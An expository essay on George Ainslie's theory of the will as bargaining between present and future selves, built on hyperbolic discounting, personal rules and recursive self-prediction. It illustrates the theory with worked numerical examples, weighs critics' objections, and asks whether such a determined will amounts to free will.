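# George Ainslie's theory of the will as bargaining with one's future selves, and whether it amounts to free will

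## The problem of free will and what Ainslie set out to explain

George Ainslie is an American psychiatrist and behavioural economist who explains the human will as bargaining between a person's present and future selves. In his account, a person is a population of partly conflicting interests that dominate at different times. Her present choice changes what she can expect herself to choose later, and that expectation becomes one of her motives. Ainslie accepts that earlier causes fix the outcome of every such choice. He argues that the process still counts as will, and that it is what people notice when they feel free.

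Suppose a dieter looks up a restaurant's menu in the afternoon and decides to have the salad and no dessert. At nine that evening, a waiter wheels a chocolate cake past her table and she orders a slice. By the time she gets home, she regrets it. She learned nothing new between afternoon and evening, since she already knew how the cake would taste and what a slice would mean for her diet. Why did she act against her own plan? Suppose also that someone with complete knowledge of her brain, her upbringing and the waiter's route could have shown that she was always going to order the cake. Would her choice still be free, and would she be responsible for it?

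Philosophers have mostly treated these as separate questions. In his 2011 book chapter *'Free Will' as Recursive Self-Prediction*, Ainslie says he thinks this is a mistake. He says writers on freedom have always looked at choices in single moments, without asking how a person's expectations about her later choices affect the present one. If he is right, we should look for the dieter's freedom in the trouble she has with her own plans.

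### Acting against one's own plan

The dieter's failing is traditionally called akrasia, a Greek word for acting against one's own better judgement. *It will be worth it, in the end*, a paper that models everyday choices over time, lists other examples involving smoking, drinking, procrastination, homework and saving too little.

Two explanations have come down from antiquity. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates compares pleasures to objects that look larger when they are near, and concludes that people choose badly because they lack skill in measuring. This implies that education is the cure, but Ainslie observes in *Unpublished material*, a set of notes for his website, that sages have tried it for centuries without coming close to eliminating the problem. The other explanation divides the person in two. Plato also pictured the soul as a chariot with an unruly horse, and later writers replaced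 the horse with the Devil, Freud's id or a "hot" system in the brain. According to Scott-Kakures (2002), in *Breakdown of Will*, a philosopher's review of Ainslie's book of that name, this explanation does not account for why reason wins on one occasion and appetite on another.

Ainslie keeps Socrates' comparison but gives up the hope that instruction can provide a cure. He holds that a reward's value rises so steeply as the reward gets closer (a pattern called hyperbolic discounting) that a preference can reverse just because time passes. The dieter genuinely preferred slimness in the afternoon and cake at nine o'clock.

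Scott-Kakures questions whether this explains akrasia in the narrower sense many philosophers intend, in which a person eats the cake even as she judges that she would do better to leave it alone. A reversal of preference between afternoon and evening explains a conflict spread over time, but less clearly explains a conflict within one moment. Ainslie answers that the judgement is itself a bargaining ploy, in this case a failed one. Scott-Kakures found this idea remarkable and wanted Ainslie to say more about it. The reservation limits what Ainslie can claim to have explained, but it hardly affects his account of the ordinary experience of breaking a resolution.

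### Can a caused choice be free?

Determinism is the thesis that earlier events, together with the laws of nature, fix every event, including choices. In the Metanexus essay *Free Will*, the philosopher Robert Kane puts it more briefly, saying that given the past, there is only one possible future. Indeterminism is the opposing thesis that the same past could lead to different futures.

Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true. In 1748, David Hume defined "liberty" as "a power of acting or not acting, according to the determinations of the will". By that standard the dieter was free, because she wanted the cake, nobody forced it on her, and she could have refused it if she had wanted to. Hume's definition doesn't address what caused her to want it.

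Incompatibilists hold that people can't have free will if determinism is true. Some of them, called libertarians (the word has no political meaning here), believe that people have free will, and therefore that determinism is false of at least some choices. Others, called hard determinists, accept determinism and conclude that nobody has free will.

William James took the libertarian side in an 1884 lecture. He said that he could walk home by Oxford Street or Divinity Avenue, and that after taking one he could not say the other had been impossible. To allow for this, James supposed that the parts of the world have some "loose play" on one another, so that settling one part does not settle all the rest. His main concern was moral responsibility, which he feared determinism would destroy.

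Kane, also a libertarian, argues that a definition like Hume's captures only "surface" freedom. People could do whatever they wanted in a society that had conditioned them from birth to want only what they could have, as in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. They would be free to act on their wills but would have had no say in forming them.

Ainslie, a behavioural scientist, describes this dispute as a seeming contradiction between two propositions that people insist on. The first is that pre-existing factors fully cause all events, and the second is that they do not always cause a person's choices. Hume thought the dispute was "purely verbal", but Ainslie argues that it must be substantive because so many rewordings have failed to settle it. He concludes that people have misunderstood either physical causation or the will.

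Ainslie quickly dismisses the first possibility. Quantum mechanics allows chance at the level of particles, but that chance averages out in anything large enough to observe, just as a river flows downhill although some of its water molecules are always moving upstream. The physiologist John Eccles tried to get round this by proposing that a non-physical self acts on the brain through a single, strategically placed neuron. Ainslie objects that this only hides the responsible agent inside something very small and leaves its powers unexplained. He concludes that the will needs re-examining. His argument rebuts particular proposals but does not show that every choice is determined. He assumes determinism and asks how much of freedom is compatible with it.

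### Three requirements for a free choice

Ainslie reviews the philosophical literature, relying on the philosopher Ishtiyaque Haji's survey of compatibilist views, to identify what an account of free will would have to preserve. He reduces the conditions to three: unpredictability, initiative and moral responsibility.

Unpredictability means that nobody, including the chooser, can be certain of the choice in advance, even if they know all the incentives that bear on it. Ainslie reads "I could have done otherwise" in this way. He argues that James's remark about the two streets, as a report of experience, means only "for all I know I can take Oxford Street". James's example had low stakes, but the same wording fits a drinker who thinks that, for all she knows, her effort to stay sober tonight will succeed. Ainslie has turned a statement about what was possible into one about what the chooser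 knew. Incompatibilists will say that he has changed the subject, and much of the later argument depends on whether he has.

Ainslie uses "initiative" to mean that the chooser adds something to the incentives she finds in place. If she only acts on whichever incentive is strongest, she is what he calls a throughput, with incentives going in and actions coming out. Some philosophers have looked for the chooser's contribution in higher-level reflection. Robert Nozick proposed that people assign weights to their motives, and Gerald Dworkin proposed that they critically examine their own preferences. Ainslie objects that one can ask what motivates the reflection, and then what motivates that, without end. He also objects that setting up one's motives in advance is different from starting an action now. He finds a better hint in Immanuel Kant, who held that reason starts actions chiefly by holding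 back urges that break the moral law. That ties freedom to self-control, which the dieter was short of.

People are morally responsible for an act if it makes sense to praise or blame them for it. Ainslie notes that discussions of moral responsibility tend to start from the need to preserve it and then look for a justification. Those who accept determinism have usually treated blame either as a threat that gives people a reason to behave or, as Peter Strawson did, as a set of ingrained reactions that no argument could remove. Neither account captures the common feeling that a wrongdoer deserves blame.

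A libertarian would call the list incomplete. Kane also requires ultimate responsibility, meaning that if a woman's character and motives are enough to explain her choice, she must be at least partly responsible for having them. Ainslie does not try to meet this condition. He introduces the three properties on his list as those of a "subjectively free will", so his standard is what a person needs to experience a choice as free.

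### Why unpredictability is not enough

If unpredictability alone explained why choices feel free, Ainslie's task would be easier, because a determined process can easily be unpredictable. The philosopher Daniel Dennett has pointed out that nobody can tell the pseudorandom numbers that a computer generates by rule from the numbers produced by radioactive decay. A determined choice should therefore feel just like an undetermined one if the person making it cannot foresee it.

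But neither has to feel like a choice. Suppose that a random event in the dieter's brain sent her hand towards the cake. This would surprise her and anyone who had been studying her motives, but she wouldn't feel that she had decided anything. Ainslie takes this point from Galen Strawson, who used it against theories that base freedom on subatomic chance. Strawson argued that a person would feel she had come across such choices rather than made them.

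The objection also applies to unpredictability without chance. James Garson had suggested that choice is chaotic in the technical sense, meaning that feedback within the process lets a tiny difference at the start produce a very different result. Chaos is compatible with determinism and would explain why people cannot predict their choices from their motives. But one critic whom Ainslie quotes remarked that if chaos were enough for free will, weather systems and chaotic pendulums would have it too. Kane asked why choosing chaotically would not feel like being overtaken by an epileptic fit.

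Ainslie concludes that unpredictability is necessary but not sufficient for the experience of freedom. He thinks the feedback in Garson's suggestion is the right sort of mechanism, but that it has to be located in the person's own effort to control herself. He proposes recursive self-prediction, in which a person's forecast of her own choice changes her incentives for that choice, which in turn changes the forecast.

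### From pigeons to the will

Ainslie came to the problem of free will from psychiatry and behavioural research rather than philosophy. According to the biography on his website, Picoeconomics, he attended Yale College and Harvard Medical School, then began working in the laboratory of the behavioural psychologist Richard Herrnstein while completing his training as a psychiatrist. Herrnstein was known for the matching law, which says that animals divide their behaviour among options in proportion to the reward each yields. Ainslie came upon hyperbolic discounting as an aspect of that law. He then combined animal research with clinical practice at the Veterans Affairs Medical Center in Coatesville, Pennsylvania, and later also held a chair in economics at the University of Cape Town.

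Ainslie's 1974 paper "Impulse control in pigeons" reported that some of the birds learned to peck a key whose only effect was to stop a small, early food reward from being offered to them afterwards. In effect, they removed a temptation ahead of time, presumably without any insight into their own weakness. His long 1975 article, "Specious reward", built a general theory of impulsiveness around such findings.

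*Picoeconomics* (1992) extended the theory to the whole person. Ainslie coined the title to mean "micro-micro-economics", because ordinary microeconomics studies bargaining among individuals and he wanted to study bargaining inside one. *Breakdown of Will* (2001) began as an editor's invitation to summarise that long and difficult book, but it also added a good deal to it. Scott-Kakures points out that the later book's title refers both to the failures of will seen in addiction and procrastination and to taking the will apart to see how it works. In 2005 the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published a précis of *Breakdown of Will* with commentaries by other researchers, including critics of the theory.

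The 2011 chapter is the only item with "free will" in its title on the Picoeconomics publication list, which runs to 2021. Ainslie had always treated willpower as resolve, meaning an intention that a person keeps because she sees more at stake than the present temptation. In the last entry on the list, "Willpower with and without effort" (2021), he revises his account of self-control by adding suppression, the effort of keeping one's mind off the temptation, and examines how the two work together.

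Since then he has turned to reward that people produce for themselves in imagination. He published "Behavioral construction of the future" in 2023. Ainslie (2024) argued in *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards* that addictions and ordinary goals depend on the same kind of reward and differ only in its timing, an addiction being a preference that does not last. In a further commentary in 2025, he suggested that self-generated reward may select all the mental processes that people can modify. The 2024 and 2025 commentaries do not discuss free will, so the 2011 chapter is still the text to judge him by.

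### The claim to test

In that chapter Ainslie says that the will is determined and mechanistic, the product of simpler processes that one can specify. He also says that it meets the compatibilists' requirements for being free, and that these are close to what people ordinarily mean by freedom. In his view, the feeling of being free is "the accurate introspection of a discrete natural process", not an illusion.

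Ainslie argues against those who dismiss the feeling of freedom as an illusion. He writes that incompatibilists have been able to explain it only that way, which is fair to hard determinists but overlooks libertarians such as Kane, who think the feeling is sound. He is responding more directly to a 2004 paper by the psychologists Joshua Greene and Jonathan Cohen. They hold that every decision is a mechanical process, and that a separate part of human psychology makes people see one another as free agents anyway. Ainslie objects that this leaves a person divided between "an obedient motivation-follower and a somewhat deluded introspector".

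Whether introspection is accurate depends on what people feel when they choose. If the dieter feels that her choice is not settled until she has finished settling it, her feeling could be true of a process in which her own forecasts help decide the outcome. If she feels that nothing before her made her choose as she did, her feeling is false on Ainslie's own account, because he describes choices as "completely predetermined". Greene and Cohen think that people do require something of the second kind, and that they regard others as moral agents only if they see them as uncaused causes. Ainslie concedes that his process will not produce the sense of being an unmoved mover, "whatever that would feel like", and he dismisses the demand for a true first cause as "cosmological fantasy". That dismissal is a claim about what ordinary experience contains, and it needs evidence.

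It is also unclear how much evidence Ainslie can offer. The chapter opens with the hope that recent empirical findings might resolve the free-will dispute. But according to the overview of the theory on Picoeconomics, while the underlying discounting is well established, many of the theory's implications remain untested and some may be impossible to test by experiment. The example it gives is a mental process that predicts its own future activity, and Ainslie's account of freedom rests on that process.

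## From delayed rewards to a self made of competing interests

Ainslie's theory starts from the question of how much value a reward loses when a person has to wait for it. Almost everyone discounts delayed rewards to some extent. Ainslie and Monterosso remark in *Will as Intertemporal Bargaining* that nobody now thinks rationality means preferring $1,001 in a year to $1,000 today. The dispute is over the shape of the curve along which value falls as the delay grows, and Ainslie derives most of his picture of the person from that shape.

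### Two ways to discount a delay

Banks and economists use exponential discounting, which removes the same fraction of the remaining value for every unit of delay:

V = A × δ^D

V is the reward's present value, A is its value if it came immediately, D is the delay, and δ is a constant between 0 and 1. Picoeconomics gives the example of a new car that is worth $20,000 to a buyer today but only $18,000 if she has to wait a year. She discounts its value by 10 per cent a year (δ = 0.9), so the same car two years away is worth $16,200 to her.

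Economists treat this as the rational way to discount because it keeps preferences consistent. Delaying two rewards by the same extra time multiplies their values by the same number, so the one that was worth more still is. With almost any other curve, the order will sometimes change just because time has passed. In *Hyperbolic discounting versus conditioning and framing*, Ainslie warns that this would make a person a "money pump", because a competitor could keep buying things from her when her valuation dipped and selling them back when it rose.

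Ainslie holds that people and other animals nevertheless discount hyperbolically unless they have learned to compensate. He uses a formula from the behavioural psychologist James Mazur, which fits choices in experiments better than the exponential one does:

V = A / (1 + kD)

The constant k expresses impatience, and a higher k makes value fall faster with delay. To compare the two formulas, suppose a person whose k is 1 per day can choose between a smaller-sooner reward of 40 units and a larger-later reward of 100 units that comes three days after it. An exponential discounter, for whom a reward loses 30 per cent of its remaining value with each day of delay (δ = 0.7), faces the same choice.

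| Time until the smaller reward | Hyperbolic value of 40 | Hyperbolic value of 100 | Exponential value of 40 | Exponential value of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 3.6 | 7.1 | 1.13 | 0.97 |
| 1 day | 20 | 20 | 28 | 24 |
| None | 40 | 25 | 40 | 34.3 |

Ten days before the smaller reward is due, the hyperbolic discounter values the larger one about twice as highly. One day before, she is indifferent, and when the smaller reward is due she prefers it. The exponential discounter always prefers the smaller reward, and by the same ratio. If he discounted by only 20 per cent a day, he would always prefer the larger one.

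The reversal comes from the denominator of Mazur's formula. Ten days before the smaller reward is due, the three extra days raise the denominator only from 11 to 14. When the smaller reward is due, the same three days raise it from 1 to 4. The formula doesn't always produce a reversal. If k were below 0.5 per day, this person would value the larger reward more highly even when she could have the smaller one immediately, and she would wait.

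Ainslie likes to demonstrate the effect on audiences. Scott-Kakures quotes his report that more than half of a roomful of people usually say they would rather have $100 now than $200 in three years, but that virtually everyone prefers $200 in nine years to $100 in six. The second choice is the same as the first, except that both rewards come six years later.

Ainslie (2003), in *A Selectionist Model of the Ego*, suggests that discounting may be unstable because people perceive delay as they perceive warmth, brightness and weight, judging changes in proportion to the starting level. *Picoeconomics* adds that the instability did other animals little harm, because their instincts immediately reward behaviour that benefits them in the long run. Humans inherited the same curve and only later developed enough foresight to be troubled by it. These arguments make the curve plausible, but the evidence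 for it has to come from experiments.

### Other explanations for a change of mind

A reversal of preference doesn't prove that the underlying curve is hyperbolic. In the most familiar alternative explanation, the dieter discounts exponentially until she sees the cake, which triggers a sudden craving that raises its value above that of being slim. Ainslie objects that cues precede nearly all rewards, including those that people seem to discount rationally. Someone who has often given in should learn to expect the craving and allow for it from the start. Cake would then look better to her all afternoon, and she would plan to eat it. The craving could keep causing reversals only if it kept surprising her, yet addicts often foresee their lapses well enough to take precautions.

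This argument assumes that the craving is part of what makes the cake rewarding. Someone could reject that assumption if they think the craving distorts the dieter's judgement without making the cake more rewarding. Ainslie accepts that sudden cravings are common and need explaining. He denies only that they explain temporary preferences in general.

Another suggestion is that people discount different kinds of reward at different rates, for instance cake quickly and slimness slowly. Exponential curves with different rates can cross, but this doesn't explain why preferences also reverse when both rewards are of the same kind, as with the sums of money above. Random fluctuation in people's valuations doesn't explain the reversals either. Exponential curves move further apart as the rewards approach, so chance should cause fewer reversals, or at least no more, when the smaller reward is close.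 But experimenters find that preferences switch to the smaller reward as it becomes imminent.

The economist David Laibson's alternative is harder to dismiss because it also produces preference reversals. His curve gives special weight to anything immediate and discounts everything else exponentially. Ainslie objects that nothing else in nature follows a curve with such a step and that the experimental data show a smooth decline. In a 2021 reply to twenty-six commentators, Ainslie said that none appeared to dispute hyperbolic discounting, but that some thought other models could make the same predictions, for example by treating delay as a form of risk. Much of this disagreement doesn't affect the theory of competing interests, which requires only that preferences reverse in a regular way that a person can learn to anticipate.

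### Would immediate rewards be irresistible?

The psychologist Bruce Bridgeman (2005) made a more basic objection in *Hyperbolas and hyperbole*. A hyperbola has a vertical asymptote, a line that the curve approaches as it rises without limit. Bridgeman called this a "fatal flaw" because it implied that people could never resist an immediate reward, whatever the consequences.

He would be right about the simplest formula, V = A/D, in which value becomes infinite as the delay shrinks to nothing. Ainslie and Monterosso encourage this reading when they summarise the finding as value "divided by" delay. But the denominator in Mazur's formula also contains a 1, so V equals A at zero delay, and 40 units available now are worth exactly 40. The asymptote of Mazur's curve lies at a delay of −1/k, which in the example means a day after the reward has arrived, so nobody choosing in advance ever reaches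 it. Future consequences also still matter under the formula. If the larger reward were 200 units instead of 100, it would be worth 50 when the smaller one came due, and the person would wait.

A weaker version of the objection still holds. An immediate reward keeps its full value while later rewards lose some of theirs, so a person with a high k will give up a large later reward for a small immediate one. But addicted people do behave like that, so this prediction hardly counts against the formula.

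Bridgeman also said that hyperbolic theories work only in simple situations, and he preferred theories that allow for intermediate, unconscious choices. Ainslie would agree that two curves alone cannot determine most real decisions. In his reply to Bridgeman and the other critics, *A bazaar of opinions mostly fit within picoeconomics* (2005), he called the evidence for hyperbolic discounting "overwhelming" and said that his model could accommodate any mechanisms of self-control they had specified.

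### Choosing for several weeks at once

The same curve that produces temptation also gives people a way to resist it. Suppose that a person faces the choice between 40 and 100 units every week. When the first smaller reward is due, she has to make a single choice for several weeks, taking either all the smaller rewards or all the larger ones, which is called bundling. Ainslie assumes that she values a series by adding up the discounted values of its rewards, an assumption that experiments with short series support.

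In the first week the smaller reward is ahead by 15 units (40 to 25). The second week's pair is further away, and she values its smaller reward at 5 and its larger one at 9.1. Including it reduces the lead by about 4 units. The third pair reduces it by another 2.9 and the fourth by 2.2, with each further pair contributing less. With eight pairs, the smaller rewards are still slightly ahead in total, by 53.7 to 53.4. With nine, the larger rewards are ahead by 55.1 to 54.4. The later pairs reverse her overall preference because they are far enough away that she prefers the larger reward in each.

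Exponential sums never change order in this way. For the exponential discounter, putting a pair off by a week multiplies both of its values by δ^7. The two totals are therefore

40 × (1 + δ^7 + δ^14 + …) and 100δ^3 × (1 + δ^7 + δ^14 + …)

The expression in brackets is the same in both totals, so it cannot affect which is larger. With δ at 0.7, nine smaller rewards are worth 43.6 and nine larger ones 37.4, the same ratio as for a single pair. This is why Ainslie thinks the old advice to act on principle makes sense only if people's curves are more bowed than exponential ones. The curves need not be exactly hyperbolic, because Laibson's also favours larger rewards at a distance and so can have the same effect.

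Bundling will not overcome every temptation. If the later reward were 50 units instead of 100, the person would still prefer it from two weeks away. But once the first smaller reward was due, even bundling a lifetime of weekly pairs would not make her wait.

### How interests form

Ainslie uses learning to connect discount curves to a divided self. In his usage, reward is whatever makes a person more likely to repeat the behaviour that led to it. For example, the taste of ice cream rewards walking home past the shop and thinking of reasons why today is an exception, while slimness rewards reading menus in advance and keeping the freezer empty. *Selfish goals must compete for the common currency of reward* (Ainslie, 2014) defines an interest as the set of behaviours and thoughts that depend on a particular source of reward.

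If the dieter always ranked slimness above ice cream, the ice-cream habits would go unrewarded and die out. Because her preference keeps reversing, both sets of habits succeed often enough to survive. Ainslie thought this step was missing from a rival theory, proposed in 2014 by the psychologists Julie Huang and John Bargh, in which competing goals drive behaviour, each as if selfishly concerned with its own completion. He welcomed their view that no master self coordinates the goals. But he said they had not explained how one goal wins out over another, and so could not explain why contradictory goals persist instead of one defeating the other for good.

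In practice, Ainslie counts two interests as separate only if one gives the person a motive to forestall the other. Someone who likes both chocolate and vanilla ice cream has a single interest in this sense, because she can choose chocolate today and vanilla tomorrow. While she wants chocolate, she has nothing to gain from preventing herself from choosing vanilla later. Someone torn between ice cream and a diet has two interests, because she prefers them at different times and choosing one spoils the other. When she prefers the diet, she has a reason to act in advance against her later preference for ice cream.

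Picoeconomics points out that an interest in getting drunk will fail if it brings the prospect of becoming an alcoholic, and that an interest in staying sober will fail if it rules out too much present comfort. The drinker almost always has reasons to want both some drinking and some restraint, so neither interest can completely ignore the other's rewards.

### One currency and no ruler

Ice cream can compete with a diet only if the person can compare them. Ainslie argues that she compares all her options by a single measure, reward. She has one body and limited attention, so doing one thing usually means not doing another. Even if her brain had a separate centre for each kind of reward, some process would have to determine which centre controlled her hand, and Ainslie would count that process as the real reward centre.

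Ainslie and Monterosso support this with findings from neurophysiology. Rats that could press a lever to stimulate certain parts of their brains kept pressing for hours, until they were too weak to continue. Cocaine excites the same areas. In people, the circuitry that includes those areas becomes active when they win a dollar, taste juice or see an attractive face. But reward in Ainslie's sense doesn't have to be pleasant, since it includes whatever draws a person into panicking or brooding over her failures.

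That breadth creates a difficulty, because if reward just means whatever makes an option win, the claim that people choose the most rewarding option cannot be false. Ainslie replies that experimenters can measure reward with mathematical precision and see it at work in brain scans. The claim does have empirical content if such measurements predict choices that researchers have not yet observed. The argument from having one body shows only that a person must somehow rank her options when she acts. The ranking need not come from a single quantity that she discounts along a single curve.

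Ainslie pictures the ego as a marketplace in which a person has to sell each plan to herself again at later moments. "We don't stand above this competition and choose; we are this competition," he writes on Picoeconomics. He compares the ego to Adam Smith's invisible hand, the order that arises in a market when nobody is directing it. His account replaces the common view that the self does the ranking, which he traces to a Renaissance picture of the ego as a king commanding obedient muscles. Later writers updated the king to a general or a chief executive.

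Ainslie leaves a central self out of his theory, and rejects Plato's divided soul, because neither would explain why self-control succeeds against cake, for example, but fails against cigarettes. He makes the same objection to psychologists who compare willpower to a muscle, since a muscle needs something to direct it. Anyone who proposes a central self therefore has to explain how it decides. This does not prove that people lack one, but Ainslie thinks a good explanation would make a central self unnecessary.

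### Ways of committing oneself in advance

An exponential discounter would never give anything up to have fewer options, because he expects his preferences to stay the same. The hyperbolic discounter in the example can foresee that she will take the smaller reward if it is available. Ten days ahead, she values the larger reward at 7.1 units and the smaller one at 3.6, so she has reason to give up as much as 3.5 units of present value to make the smaller one unavailable. Ainslie's pigeons did something similar when they pecked a key to prevent an early reward from being offered. She has to act early, because by the last day she will no longer want to.

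Some ways to do this rely on outside constraints. A person can hand over her wallet before going into a tempting shop, put her savings where she can't easily withdraw them, or take a drug that changes her appetite. She can also tell her friends what she has resolved, so that failing would embarrass her. According to Picoeconomics, social approval was the greatest constraint on impulsive choice until around 1600, when people began to put more emphasis on individual conscience. Such constraints can last a long time, but they are often burdensome or unavailable, and friends can only disapprove of what they know about. Scott-Kakures imagines telling everyone that he is giving up cigarettes, then taking long drives alone in the country to smoke.

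A person can also control her attention. The dieter might keep her eyes off the dessert trolley, or refuse to think about whether she wants anything from it. Ainslie compares this to a chairman who avoids holding a vote. It can work against brief urges such as panic, and under hypnosis it can even take away the emotional part of pain. But Ainslie also likens it to holding one's breath. An addict's craving lasts for hours or days, so sooner or later she will reconsider.

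Finally, she can control her emotions. Some emotions strengthen themselves once they start, so she can stop one early or cultivate another that works against it. Someone who is afraid of losing her temper might refuse to dwell on the first insult, or try to sympathize with the person who insulted her. This is easiest well in advance. When the emotion is about to start, avoiding it may just mean controlling one's attention.

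These methods keep the temptation out of reach or out of mind, so they don't fit what people usually mean by willpower. William James, by contrast, described a person who resolves to resist while keeping both alternatives steadily in view. Ainslie explains that ability by personal rules, which make each choice a test case for later ones.

### Is an "interest" more than a metaphor?

Ainslie describes interests as waging war and arranging truces. A discount curve cannot literally do either, but much of this language can be translated into statements about behaviour. For example, "the diet interest forestalls the ice-cream interest" means that the dieter has learned to keep the freezer empty because doing so has led to rewards that she values from a distance. No part of her needs to plan strategically to learn this, and the pigeons did not need to either.

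Although the language translates easily, the word "interest" adds the implication that the behaviours in each set persist or disappear together. If drinking stopped being rewarding, we would expect the drinker to stop hiding bottles and making excuses as well as drinking. Researchers could check that without knowing anything about hyperbolic discounting.

Scott-Kakures wondered whether hyperbolic discounting explains why people act against their better judgement or merely represents it. A curve that a researcher fitted to a choice someone had already made would only represent it. But once a person's k is known, the formula predicts how far ahead her preference will change and how many choices she must bundle before it changes back. These predictions could be wrong, so the formula does more than redescribe her behaviour, though it doesn't explain why her k is high or low.

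The step from curves to interacting interests is less exact. The psychologists Sanabria and Killeen (2005) credited Ainslie with showing how complex inner agents could emerge from simple processes, but complained that he had underspecified the rules by which interests compete and cooperate. Their complaint is fair, because although Mazur's formula gives a value for each reward in the example, no comparable formula gives the chance that the dieter will accept an excuse, or predicts whether she will see tonight's dessert as one of a series or as a special occasion.

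Ainslie also divides the person in two ways. Sometimes he divides the person into interests, such as an interest in drinking, which can last for years as its influence rises and falls. Elsewhere he describes a present self bargaining with future selves, each of which exists only for a time and may contain several interests. The second division matters more for his account of the will, because bargaining requires someone who can form expectations about what the other side will do. These expectations belong to the person at a given moment, not to a set of habits, and they change from one moment to the next. "Interest" is therefore a reasonable name for the behaviour that a particular reward sustains, but it becomes a metaphor when Ainslie describes interests as negotiating.

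The person in the example needs such expectations because, in ordinary life, nothing forces her to choose for all nine weeks at once. When the first smaller reward is due, she can plan to take it and then choose the larger rewards from next week onwards. She values that plan at 70.1 units, compared with 55.1 for choosing the larger rewards every time. But the plan is worth that much only if she can expect to keep to it next week, when another smaller reward will be due.

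## How predicting one's own choices could create a will

The plan to take 40 units today and start choosing the larger rewards next week appeals to the person only while she trusts it. If she adopts it again every week, she will never collect a larger reward. Ainslie has ruled out an inner governor who could hold her to her word, so he must explain how her present motives could make the plan less attractive. He proposes that she stops trusting it, because taking the smaller reward today is evidence that she will take the smaller one next week too.

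### Tonight's choice as a test case

The philosopher Michael Bratman has used the example of a pianist who plays at a club every night. At dinner beforehand, a friend offers her a second glass of wine. She knows that a second glass spoils her playing. For most of the day she would rather play well, but with the wine in front of her, she would rather drink it, just this once.

One poor performance may not matter much to her. Ainslie (2009), in *Recursive Self-Prediction in Self-Control and its Failure*, observes that a single piece of chocolate adds no detectable weight to a dieter, but if she eats it, she loses the expectation that she will stick to her diet. The pianist loses something similar if she accepts the wine only because she wants it. She will be at the same table tomorrow, so she has to expect that she will accept again. If she refuses, she has some reason to expect a run of good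 performances. That prospect appeals to her now, while the wine is in front of her, perhaps enough to make her refuse.

This is what Ainslie means by recursive self-prediction. In the earlier example, the person bundled several weeks' rewards because she had to choose for all of them at once. The pianist still chooses one evening at a time, but her belief that the evenings will go the same way has a similar effect.

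People rarely describe their self-control like this. Ainslie (2021), in *Willpower with and without effort*, says they may feel they are staking their self-esteem, their good character, their relationship with God or the approval of a dead relative, or they may have only a vague sense that they are likely to keep doing what they see themselves do this time. He thinks all of these work as stakes against temptation. This lets him apply the theory very widely, but it also lets him explain away anyone's denial that they make such predictions.

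### Rules, excuses and bright lines

If the pianist resolves never to drink a second glass before a performance, and treats each evening as a test of that resolution, she has what Ainslie calls a personal rule, which nobody else enforces. He compares it to a self-enforcing contract, which the parties keep because each would lose more from its collapse than from honouring it. Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, gives the example of countries that avoid using a nuclear weapon for fear that nuclear warfare would become general, even though no world government forces them to.

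The pianist can break her rule and stay fairly confident of keeping it later if she can tell herself that tonight is an exception. Perhaps it is New Year's Eve, and a drink then need not make her expect to drink on 2 January. But her birthday might also be an exception, and so might her friend's birthday, and Saturdays. She also can't be sure how she will see tonight's reason tomorrow, and if she decides it was only an excuse, she will trust herself less from then on. Someone simply overwhelmed by craving wouldn't need a reason, and Ainslie points out that people would have no incentive for this sort of legalism if only the present choice were at stake.

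Some rules leave less room for argument than others. Ainslie calls a boundary a bright line if a person can't move it a little without obviously abandoning it. The boundary between drinking nothing and drinking something is an example. The pianist's limit of one glass is less bright, since glasses vary in size and her friend may top hers up. Dieters are worse off, because they have to eat something and more than one diet is reasonable. Ainslie thinks this helps explain why more people give up smoking for good than keep weight off, although the two tasks differ in many other ways.

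### A prisoner's dilemma without retaliation

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, or acting selfishly, whatever the other does. Yet both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. When the same players meet repeatedly, each can answer a defection by defecting next time, and that threat gives both a reason to cooperate. Ainslie sees a similar structure in a person's successive choices. Tonight the pianist would most like to drink and have all her later selves abstain. Tomorrow she will again want to drink and leave abstaining to later selves. If she always acts on that wish, she will play badly every night, and even tonight she prefers always playing well to that.

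The comparison with ordinary players fails on punishment, because tomorrow's self has no wish to punish tonight's self and couldn't, since tonight's self will be gone. Bratman and others have objected that without retaliation this is not a true prisoner's dilemma. Ainslie agrees that later selves don't retaliate, but replies that lost confidence leads to the same outcome. If the pianist drinks tonight, she will remember it tomorrow and doubt that she will abstain on later nights. She will then have less to gain by abstaining tomorrow, and will probably drink again. A recovering alcoholic has the same reason to avoid a first drink, which would make her doubt her future sobriety and leave her little reason to stay sober tonight.

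Lost confidence also harms the person who makes the choice. Tonight's self will not be there for next month's performances, but she already cares about them, at a discount, and her hopes for them fall as soon as she decides to drink. In that respect, the loss of confidence works faster than retaliation, which comes only some time after a defection.

### How much confidence does it take?

The earlier example can show how strong this effect has to be. The figures are an illustration, not measurements. The person can have 40 units now or 100 units in three days, which she values at 25, so resisting costs her 15 units of present value. On the other side are the later weekly pairs, in each of which she currently prefers the larger reward. Let V be the total amount by which she values the larger rewards in those pairs above the smaller ones. Let p be the chance that she will choose the larger reward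 in any later week if she resists today, and q the chance if she gives in today, both as she estimates them. Resisting pays if

(p − q) × V > 15

With twenty later pairs, V is 22.7, so p − q has to exceed 0.66 for someone to resist. If she expects to keep her rule 90 per cent of the time after resisting today and 10 per cent of the time after giving in, she stands to lose 18.2 units by giving in, so she will resist. If she expects 80 and 20 per cent, she stands to lose 13.6 units and will take the smaller reward.

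This threshold is demanding because she has to believe that one choice makes the difference between usually keeping her rule and usually breaking it. If she looks ahead to a year of later pairs, V rises to 30.6 and the threshold falls to 0.49, whereas with only eight later pairs it is 0.96. The threshold applies to the difference between p and q, so confidence alone does not help. If she were certain to choose well in future whatever she did today, or certain to choose badly, she would have no reason to resist today.

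A good excuse brings p and q closer together. If she thinks a birthday treat would lower her future compliance by only ten percentage points, she is risking 2.3 units to gain 15, so she will have the treat. The exponential discounter who prefers 40 units today can't use the method because he also prefers the smaller reward in every later pair, so he has nothing to stake.

So far p and q have been fixed, but they are forecasts, and the person can revise them while she is deciding. Ainslie describes a dieter who faces a tempting food and guesses that she will resist it. The guess makes the benefits of her diet seem more likely, which gives her more to lose by eating. Then she notices a plausible loophole. She might use it and later judge that she had lapsed, so her confidence falls, and she has less to lose. Eating and resisting may then appeal to her about equally until some further consideration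 sways her.

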